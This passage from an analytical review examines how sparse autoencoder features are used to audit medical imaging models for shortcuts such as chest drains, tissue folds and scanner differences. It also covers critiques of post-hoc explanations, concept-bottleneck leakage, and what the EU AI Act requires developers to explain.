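- **Remove the top $k$:** set those features to zero and keep the rest.

Keeping the top 10 features nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases, while removing more than 10 caused a sharp drop. Each intervention combines two lists, so "10" can mean up to 20 features, which is still a tiny fraction of the 16,384. The classifiers depend on something in this small group.

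To see whether the group tracks disease, Nakka drew boxes around the most active 5% of each feature's heatmap and compared them with the annotated boxes. Two boxes matched if their overlap covered at least a quarter of their combined area. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. In the fine-tuned model, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.278 for the ten strongest calcification features and from 0 to 0.316 for the ten strongest mass features. No feature in the models with the original encoder exceeded 0.085.

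These scores don't fit Nakka's description very well. Nakka reports, from example heatmaps, that seven of the ten calcification features activate strongly inside the annotated region and that the mass features align only weakly. But the average score is higher for masses (0.17) than for calcifications (0.11). Calcifications may score lower because they are small, so a box around 5% of the heatmap may be far too large even when it is in the right place. Even so, the scores are too low to support a claim that most of the important features mark the disease.

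Nakka's most interesting claim concerns feature 15699, which responds to a background region. It is active in images with and without calcifications, before and after fine-tuning, and Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding features. However, as in the earlier worked example, a feature can be active without influencing the score. Mammo-CLIP's classifier is a single linear layer, so if it works on the average over the image, its score is

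$$s = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed weight. Even if $w_i$ is large for feature 15699, the feature adds the same amount to every score if it is equally strong in every image. Two images that score 5 and 2 with the feature might score 3 and 0 without it. Their order would be the same, and so would the AUROC.

A shortcut also has to help tell the classes apart, as a chest drain does. A feature with similar average strength in both classes is unlikely to be one, although it could still add noise if its strength varies between images. One test is to set only feature 15699 to zero and compare each image's score before and after. Nakka's reported interventions removed groups of features, so they can't separate the effect of this feature from that of the calcification features removed with it.

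### Auditing a tumour detector

Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, came closer to this kind of test with a system called PICASSO. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 cancer types, produced by the pathology model Virchow2. The autoencoder has 40,960 features, about 10,000 of which are active on more than 0.1% of patches. It explains over 80% of the variance in the embeddings with only 30 active features per patch.

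Pathologists named features from the patches that activated them most, then checked the names with an image generator called Emb2Img. Kim and colleagues raised one feature's strength, kept the others fixed and used Emb2Img to generate an image from the altered embedding. Raising a feature that pathologists had named "lymphocyte", for example, added more of these immune cells to the image. This tests a name better than looking at the strongest examples does, because it shows what changes with the feature, but it doesn't show whether a classifier uses the feature.

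For that, Kim and colleagues audited a model that looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes, trained on the public CAMELYON16 slides. They ranked features by a method called Integrated Gradients. If $G(c)$ is the classifier's score for the feature strengths $c$, the contribution of feature $j$ is

$$IG_j = c_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(\alpha c)}{\partial c_j}\, d\alpha$$

To calculate feature $j$'s contribution, the method increases all the features together from zero to their actual strengths and adds up how sensitive the score is to feature $j$ along the way. The contributions sum to the total change in the score. For example, if the score is $G = c_1 c_2$ and the strengths are 2 and 3, the score is 6 and each feature contributes 3. Removing either feature would lower the score by the full 6, so a feature's contribution isn't a prediction of what would happen if it were removed.

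Kim and colleagues therefore tested the ranking by taking 1,000 images that the model had classified as tumour and setting the most important features to zero one after another. Removing the top five changed the classification to "normal" in over 80% of the images. The most important feature responded to sheets and cords of large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, and the second to a mixture of tumour cells and lymphocytes. These are sensible features for a tumour detector to use, so the audit was reassuring. But ranking by average importance favours features that matter in many images, so a shortcut that affects only a few slides could be far down the list.

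It can also be hard to tell a shortcut from a discovery, unless the feature responds to an obvious artefact such as a tissue fold. When Kim and colleagues audited a model that predicts mutations in the gene *EGFR* from images of lung cancer, two leading features responded to "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Pathologists had not previously linked this pattern to the mutation. The two features correlate with mutation status across 530 patients, at 0.19 and 0.33, but Kim and colleagues say the finding needs validation in other patients.

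### Removing tissue folds and blurred areas

Folds form when thin tissue wrinkles on the glass, and they have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues found features that represent folds by training a simple classifier on 1,000 patches with artefacts and 1,000 clean ones. They checked the candidates with Emb2Img and kept five. Removing only the two strongest made the fold disappear from the generated image in more than 80 of 100 cases.

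They then deliberately created a shortcut by training a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue. They tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours. Its sensitivity (the share of tumours it detects) averaged 0.990 on validation data with the original bias and 0.612 on the reversed data. Removing the fold features at test time, without retraining, raised sensitivity on the reversed data to 0.950.

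This is the clearest evidence in these studies that removing artefact features can change a classifier's behaviour as intended. However, the researchers already knew what the shortcut was and had labelled examples of it, and real shortcuts are likely to be less extreme. We would also need to know how often the classifier mislabelled normal tissue as tumour, because labelling more tissue "tumour" for any reason would increase sensitivity.

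*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoMIL, a system that classifies whole slides using only sparse features and leaves the search for artefacts to people. Its autoencoder has 2,048 features, but only 74 were active across 7.7 million patches of breast lymph node and prostate tissue, so it was practical to examine them all. For each active feature, a pathologist could look at the ten patches that activated it most.

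ProtoMIL's score is a weighted sum of the features, so a developer can read off how much each one contributes. Five of the 74 features turned out to represent artefacts. In the prostate model, three of the ten largest contributors had no diagnostic content and represented blurred areas or tissue borders. Sun and colleagues set the artefact and irrelevant features to zero and retrained the classifier:

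| Test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| Prostate (PANDA) | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

The higher accuracy on lymph nodes is a difference of only two or three slides out of about 130. The main result is that removing these features did little harm to the classifier's accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model now relies on more relevant features, and the remaining features are indeed more relevant. But ordinary test data can't show whether the model has become safer. Testing that would require slides on which the usual link between blur and diagnosis doesn't hold, like the reversed fold data.

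### Masking the scanner

Differences between scanners are harder to spot by eye than folds. Witte and colleagues built EXPOSE, which finds the relevant features automatically. They scanned the same 8,141 spots of prostate tissue on two machines, so the biology was identical in each pair of images. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from an image's sparse features, and masked the features whose weights pointed most strongly to scanner B. Finally, they trained a new classifier to predict relapse within five years from the remaining features, using only images from scanner A.

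They tested it on both scanners and on four sets of images that differed in other ways. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

| Test images | Original embedding | All 3,840 features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Scanner B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Very thin sections | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
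| Very thick sections | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Ten times longer in the main stain | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Average of the last four | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

On the two scanners, the best version gained about 1.2 percentage points over the original embedding. Switching to sparse features accounted for 0.9 of those points, before any masking. Changing scanners had caused little loss to correct, because the original classifier, trained only on scanner A, did slightly better on scanner B. The embedding evidently contained information about the scanner, but this did not hurt relapse prediction. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that being able to decode the scanner or hospital from an embedding does not show that a classifier relies on it.

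On the other four sets, masking 3,500 features raised the average by about 0.7 points over the original embedding. That leaves only 340 features, so it is hard to attribute the gain specifically to removing scanner information. A classifier with fewer inputs may simply generalise better. All four sets also came from the same type of scanner as the training images, and performance on thin sections stayed below the original embedding's.

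Masking too many features hurts performance, and the right number is hard to predict. With 1,024 masked, the average on the four unfamiliar sets fell to 60.2, lower than with no masking. When Witte and colleagues instead ranked features by the absolute size of their weights, masking 3,000 lowered the validation AUROC on scanner A from 71.5 to 63.7, and results varied greatly between training runs. A hospital with data from only the two scanners would probably mask 256 features, since that number worked best on those data. On the four unfamiliar sets, however, masking 256 did slightly worse than the original embedding.

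Masking can also remove useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that scanner and hospital can be related to disease severity or how patients were referred. If one hospital treats sicker patients, features that identify its scanner may also carry information about prognosis.

### Finding a shortcut is easier than fixing it

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used sparse features to find a shortcut but repaired it by other means. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with the disease had a drain and nobody else did. Its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of disease and drain was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

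Fel and colleagues then took the 120 sparse features that best separated patients with and without pneumothorax and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate how spurious each one was. Even when the prompt did not mention drains, the model flagged them, along with heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used the flagged features to sort X-rays into those with more and less of these cues. From this they derived directions in the original embedding, and they trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. Several versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

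This is a good demonstration of how a developer might use sparse features, but it still relied partly on drain labels. The researchers used the flagged features to sort X-rays from a set they had already balanced by drain status, and they chose the settings on a validation set balanced in the same way. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient accounts for 4 percentage points, and 56.0% is not much better than guessing.

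Ahsan and Wallace had mixed results when they tried to repair the racial bias directly. When the smaller Gemma model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Removing the feature lowered this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

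Dreyer and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary neurons. They found that a skin cancer model responded to reddened skin, plasters and rulers, and removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The model remained highly sensitive to these cues, and its accuracy on cases other than melanoma still fell by more than 20% when they added a red tint to the images. It worked much better to retrain the model after removing images with the artefacts and pasting artificial ones onto others at random. So it may be more useful to tell a developer which training data to change than which features to delete.

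### What these checks can miss

An audit can only find problems that occur in its data. The CAMELYON16 slides come from two Dutch hospitals, so auditors can learn little from them about how a model handles a third hospital's stain. Sparse autoencoders can also learn what is frequent in their training data and miss rare concepts in a specialised field (*Decoding Dark Matter*, 2024). In medicine, a rare implant or an unusual preparation error might be what a developer needs to find.

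The embedding also contains information that the features miss. PICASSO's 30 active features leave up to a fifth of the variance unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) used a linear formula to predict about half of the corresponding remainder in language models from the original activations, so that remainder isn't just random noise. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, since a faint colour cast could account for very little variance and still affect a classifier.

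Kim and colleagues found that predictions barely changed when they used reconstructed embeddings, which suggests that the remainder matters little for the classifiers they tested. But this result is an average, so it could hide large changes on a few unusual slides. If the hospital's classifier uses the original embedding, a shortcut in the remainder can affect patients without appearing in any list of features.

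ProtoMIL and EXPOSE avoid this gap because their classifiers receive only the sparse features. A feature that looks harmless could still contain the shortcut. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes how a model may mix lesion colours that indicate melanoma with natural variation in skin tone. Similarly, Witte and colleagues found that some scanner-related features responded to the background, but many responded to the same tissue on both scanners and differed mainly in strength. A pathologist who looked only at the examples that most strongly activate such a feature would see ordinary tissue and have no reason to remove it.

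## The case for clinical testing or simpler models

Showing sparse features to doctors and using them for internal checks are both ways of explaining an opaque model after it is built. Some critics would rather test whether the model helps patients, and others would replace it with one whose reasoning people can follow. Most of these critics were writing about heatmaps and similar methods, before anyone had trained a sparse autoencoder on medical images, so only some of their objections may still apply.

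### Why critics distrust explanations added afterwards

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way of explaining a black box, a model too complicated for people to understand. Developers train a second, simpler model to imitate the black box's predictions. They present the simpler model as the explanation, but the black box still makes the decisions.

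Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of a black box by a simpler model "must be wrong", because if the simpler model matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group a given patient is in.

Even a second model that closely matches the original's predictions could give a misleading explanation, because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well using race. An explanation based on that second model would give race as the reason for a defendant's prediction, although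 the original model never used it.

Heatmaps have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how the model used the area they mark. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other the label "transverse flute". Cinà, Röber and colleagues generally defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), but they accept this point about images.

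In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients and are more useful for studying a model's general behaviour. A doctor given an explanation for one patient has to judge whether it is sensible, often by intuition alone. Ghassemi and colleagues also distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. A model may have based its diagnosis on a shadow in the lung even though the shadow is harmless.

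Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding," in which people think they understand the model better than they do. They expect users to fit explanations into stories they already believe and to become overconfident. They also point out that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, sometimes for no reason an expert can identify.

### Testing models the way medicine tests drugs

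Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Many doctors also don't know the details of the trials behind a drug. Babic and colleagues argue that doctors can reasonably trust the drug anyway, because regulators have approved it and other experts have examined it. They suggest treating medical AI similarly.

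Medicine also has a poor record with plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected removing more tissue to make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers tested high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which they hoped would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths.

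Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to examine how a system performs when its intended users operate it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. On this view, developers would also limit a model to the tasks they had tested it on and keep monitoring it as patients and equipment change.

A well-known pneumonia model shows that a model can be accurate at one task and unsafe for another. A neural network predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have sent them home. Supporters of interpretable models see this as a reason to inspect what a model has learned. Supporters of testing reply that the model accurately predicted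 what it was trained to predict, and that nobody had tested it for allocating care.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a model helps decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for rules that everyone can inspect in advance.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat. An explanation could help developers reject a clinically implausible model before they spend money on a trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because they need to understand how the machines can fail. This is a fair point, but it mostly supports internal verification, because a radiographer needs to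 know the machine's failure modes but doesn't need a separate explanation with every image.

### Shortcuts that survive testing

Defenders of explanations also reply that a model can pass a test by using a shortcut. A pneumothorax model that detects chest drains could do well even at a second hospital if both hospitals take most of their pneumothorax X-rays after inserting a drain.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that models which seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The models failed at new hospitals, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that even good results on outside data can't rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcut may work there too. Even Rudin accepts that explanations can help find shortcuts, writing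 that either an interpretable model or an explanation method would have exposed a neural network's use of the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray machine.

A foundation model can have the problem before anyone trains a classifier on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, using X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset. In some cases, the model correctly represented two images as similar, but for the wrong reasons. Any classifier built on the model's embeddings could inherit the error.

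This reply works well against testing on past data but is weaker against the prospective trials that Babic and colleagues want, since a trial that enrolled patients before they had a drain would probably reveal the problem. An internal check could find the problem earlier and without exposing patients to a bad model, but it could also miss it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, acknowledge evidence that explanations may fail to detect spurious correlations, so a clean internal check is a poor reason to skip the trial.

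### Models that are interpretable by construction

Rudin would avoid the explanation problem by using models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with a few terms. She argues that, contrary to common belief, such models need not be less accurate, especially when the data has meaningful variables such as age or number of previous arrests. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. A model with three rules based on age, sex and previous offences is about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

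Rudin also argues that people can improve a model they understand. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

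Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Babic and colleagues say that requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning altogether. However, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a compromise. One network $g$ predicts a set of named concepts $\hat{c}$ from the image $x$, and a second network $f$ predicts the answer $\hat{y}$ from the concepts alone:

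$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays. The first network predicted ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the second used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The best versions had a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441.

A radiologist who disagrees with a predicted finding can correct it and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing just two predicted findings with the recorded ones, and the error fell to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, so the test doesn't show that they would choose the right corrections in clinical practice.

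Concept bottlenecks can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. In another test, Koh and colleagues placed each bird species against its own type of background during training and then swapped the backgrounds. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the best concept models still misidentified 48%. Somebody also has to label the concepts in the training images, and the network that predicts them is a black box, so a doctor can see that the model detected a bone spur but not why the model detected it.

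### How extra information leaks through the concepts

Concept models usually pass on a score between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no. Scores of 0.02 and 0.10 both mean that a bone spur is unlikely, but the second network can use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. A score $\hat{C}_i$ leaks information about the answer $Y$ if it reveals more about $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

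$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to decide from these two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The concepts were useless for this task, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

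In another example, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present. A network given the true values of only two concepts had an AUROC of 0.875, because the answer depended on the third whenever exactly one of those two was present. A concept model with scores for the same two concepts reached 0.999. The two scores must have carried information about the third concept, although neither was labelled with it.

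Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how leakage could affect a patient's treatment. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment based on concepts from a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change that information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to grade.

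Parisini and colleagues say that training the two networks separately and passing only yes-or-no values between them prevents leakage. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model limited to them may be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training the model to perform well when people have corrected every concept.

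This may be a good way to build a useful model, but it doesn't restore the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, but that seems too strong. If a model uses only yes-or-no answers about the listed concepts, those answers determine its prediction, even if they leave out much of what matters about the disease. With leakage, a doctor can read the whole list and still not know why the model recommended chemotherapy.

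### Which objections apply to sparse autoencoders?

Rudin's objection to approximations applies in part to sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct embeddings rather than predictions but do so imperfectly. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) therefore treats a language model that runs on reconstructed embeddings as a proxy for the original. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered 87.8% of the original embeddings' performance on later tasks. A doctor could read ten features, but they would leave out some of the information the model uses.

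An explanation can be true without being complete, though. Researchers can check the claim "Removing this feature lowers the tumour score from 0.9 to 0.2" by removing the feature and measuring the score, without reproducing the whole model. A heatmap alone gives them no such prediction to test. The complaint that explanations show only which part of the input a model uses is therefore weaker for sparse features, provided that researchers run the removal test and name the feature correctly.

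ProtoMIL and the prostate grading system avoid the approximation problem because their classifiers use only the sparse features. But this makes them resemble concept bottlenecks, and they share those models' weaknesses. Koh and colleagues warn that people can't cleanly change one concept if the model can also get the same information from outside its named concepts. The prostate system's many unnamed features could supply that information. Named features can also carry information beyond what their names describe, since their strengths are continuous numbers.

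Sparse autoencoder explanations are fully open to the objection that a plausible story can earn unjustified trust. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) warns that they may be ad hoc, because the feature strengths are effectively free parameters and researchers can enlarge the set of features without a clear reason. Medical names for the features could make these explanations more persuasive than a heatmap. In *MedSAE* (2025), a language model named the features of a chest X-ray model. The name with the highest detection accuracy, 0.82, was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". That name combines fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin, but the feature might respond to only one of them. The researchers say medical experts still need to check the results.

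Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations that don't reproduce a model's reasoning. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgements. An imperfect explanation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data were different, and Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate. Sparse features might help in the same way. But a developer who relies on this defence can't also claim that the features are the model's own reasons, and that claim was the main argument for preferring features to a language model's fluent account of its diagnosis.

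## What European law requires developers to explain

The EU AI Act will require developers of medical imaging models to document a device for regulators, tell hospitals how accurate it is and what could go wrong, and design it so that its users can interpret the output. The main duties for medical devices apply from August 2028. A map of named features might help users interpret the output, but the Act doesn't require developers to provide one or to show what their models compute. It also doesn't specify how deep an explanation must go, and it gives most patients no right to an explanation of what an imaging model did.

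### Which devices are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that certain other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I), or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Which reason applies affects when the duties begin and whether patients can ask for explanations.

Annex I covers medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to certify products.

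Most imaging models would meet both conditions. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including software that looks for disease on X-rays and mammograms, generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. Software that grades tumours from biopsy slides comes under a companion law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), because it examines tissue taken from the body. The IVDR puts software for diagnosing cancer in class C, which also requires assessment by a notified body.

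The pathology and radiology systems described so far are mostly research prototypes, which the Act does not cover until someone sells them or puts them into clinical service.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They rejected a request from MedTech Europe (2026), the medical device industry's association, to write the AI requirements into device law so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

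The European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. It removed only machinery from the list of products directly subject to the high-risk rules, so the MDR and IVDR remain on that list. The main dates are now fixed:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already offers equal protection |
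| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices, a year later than first planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Many devices will be exempt from the duties for longer. A company that sells the first unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a tumour-grading system in 2029 that has never had to comply with the Act's transparency rules. The 2030 deadline limits this exemption for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

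The duties themselves could also shrink. The Commission may limit an AI Act requirement only where product law protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. Device law already has detailed rules on testing, so the accuracy requirements seem easier to limit than those on interpreting outputs. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025, which would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

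### What regulators receive

Under Article 11 of the amended AI Act, a developer must prepare technical documentation before selling a high-risk system. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, not for the doctors who use the device. Medical device companies can combine it with the documentation that device law already requires.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. Developers must describe the system's "general logic", the main design choices and assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise. They must also include test reports, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, and an assessment of the technical measures that users need to interpret outputs.

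One item, "the relevance of the different parameters", comes close to requiring an account of the model's internals. The phrase appears in a list of design specifications, so it more plausibly refers to the main inputs and settings than to the network's weights, which is what "parameters" usually means in machine learning. No one could usefully describe the relevance of millions of weights. A developer could include a ranked list of sparse features, but a clear description of the model's inputs and architecture would probably be enough.

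The Commission could change this without a new law. It can amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, provided the additions help regulators assess whether a system complies. If tests of a model's internals became reliable enough, the Commission could require developers to submit the results.

Developers who build on another company's foundation model may need that company's help to run such tests, for example to access the model's embeddings. Under the amended Article 25, the device developer and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. This requirement doesn't apply to most components that suppliers release under a free and open-source licence. The agreement has to cover only what compliance requires, so a developer might not be able to use it to demand access for a removal test that the law doesn't require.

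Notified bodies will have to judge how much explanation is enough. Team-NB, their European association, expects a single assessment to cover both device law and the AI Act. It cites MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued in June 2025. Under this guidance, the two sets of rules are complementary, and being high-risk under the AI Act does not put a device in a higher class under the MDR or IVDR.

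Team-NB warns that notified bodies may not be ready in time, and the technical standards for putting the Act into practice are late. The Act does not specify how detailed a tumour-grading explanation must be.

### What hospitals and clinicians receive

Article 13, the Act's main transparency rule for high-risk systems, requires developers to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system professionally, which here would usually be the hospital. Patients are not deployers, and Article 13 doesn't entitle them to anything.

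The law requires "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency, which leaves much to interpretation. Suppose a device grades a biopsy as Gleason pattern 4 and gives a score of 0.91. A pathologist might assume the device is right in 91% of such cases. If expert panels agreed with it on only 70% of slides with that score, a table of past results would correct the pathologist's mistake. A map of cribriform glands would not correct it, but might help the pathologist check the grade against the tissue.

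The instructions for use of every high-risk system must state its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect these. The instructions must also describe circumstances that could create risks to health or fundamental rights.

The two items on explanation are required only "where applicable". The instructions must describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", and they must contain information that helps deployers interpret the output.

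A developer could read the first condition narrowly, so that the instructions must describe an explanation, such as a feature map, only if the device already produces one. A stricter reading would rely on the general rule at the start of the article, which has no such condition. If doctors could not interpret an output without an explanation, the developer would have to supply one, even if the device had no explanation function.

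The stricter reading is sensible, but it still allows other forms of help. *aai-institute's Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, links explanation techniques to the two conditional items and to the general rule. It describes them as contributing to transparent operation, which seems right but does not mean that the Act requires them.

Article 14 requires developers to enable the people who oversee a system in use, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Developers must also enable these overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

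Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to consider when enabling correct interpretation. A feature map could be such a tool. But if doctors found the map so persuasive that they stopped checking the slide, it would worsen automation bias. Article 14 therefore gives developers a reason to test how doctors use a map, because adding it to the screen would not by itself show that it helps with oversight.

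### Accuracy, robustness and device law

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2025)*, a legal and technical analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. A model that relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax could fail to meet Article 15 if its accuracy dropped on patients without them.

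Article 15 concerns performance, so a developer could comply by testing the model on enough patients without drains, even if nobody knew how the model worked. Internal verification would still help the developer find out which patients to test, especially if nobody had suspected the shortcut.

The MDR and IVDR, which apply now, also focus on performance. Software must be reliable and repeatable, and its developer must verify and validate it, manage its risks and tell users about its limitations. The developer must also provide clinical evidence that the device works as intended. For an IVDR device, the developer must show that what it measures is relevant to the disease, that the measurement is accurate, and that the results are clinically useful. Neither law expressly requires a device to explain individual outputs. A notified body might still ask how doctors would recognise an error, but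 the developer could answer with warnings, training or a second reading by a pathologist.

This is close to what Babic and colleagues wanted, since the main evidence for a device is how well it performs. But the AI Act will also require developers to help users interpret outputs.

### When can a patient demand an explanation?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It therefore doesn't cover a tumour grader or chest X-ray model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

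Annex III also covers some medical systems, including those that sort emergency patients by urgency and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. An imaging model that only detects bleeding in the brain would probably not be covered, but it might be if the developer also intended it to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first.

Even then, the deployer only has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, not the model's internals. A hospital might explain that the software gave a patient a low urgency score and that a nurse confirmed it after checking the patient's breathing and blood pressure. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The paper is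 not mainly about medicine, but its test would be useful here. A patient could challenge the decision by pointing out that the nurse used the wrong blood pressure reading, without knowing which features were active.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

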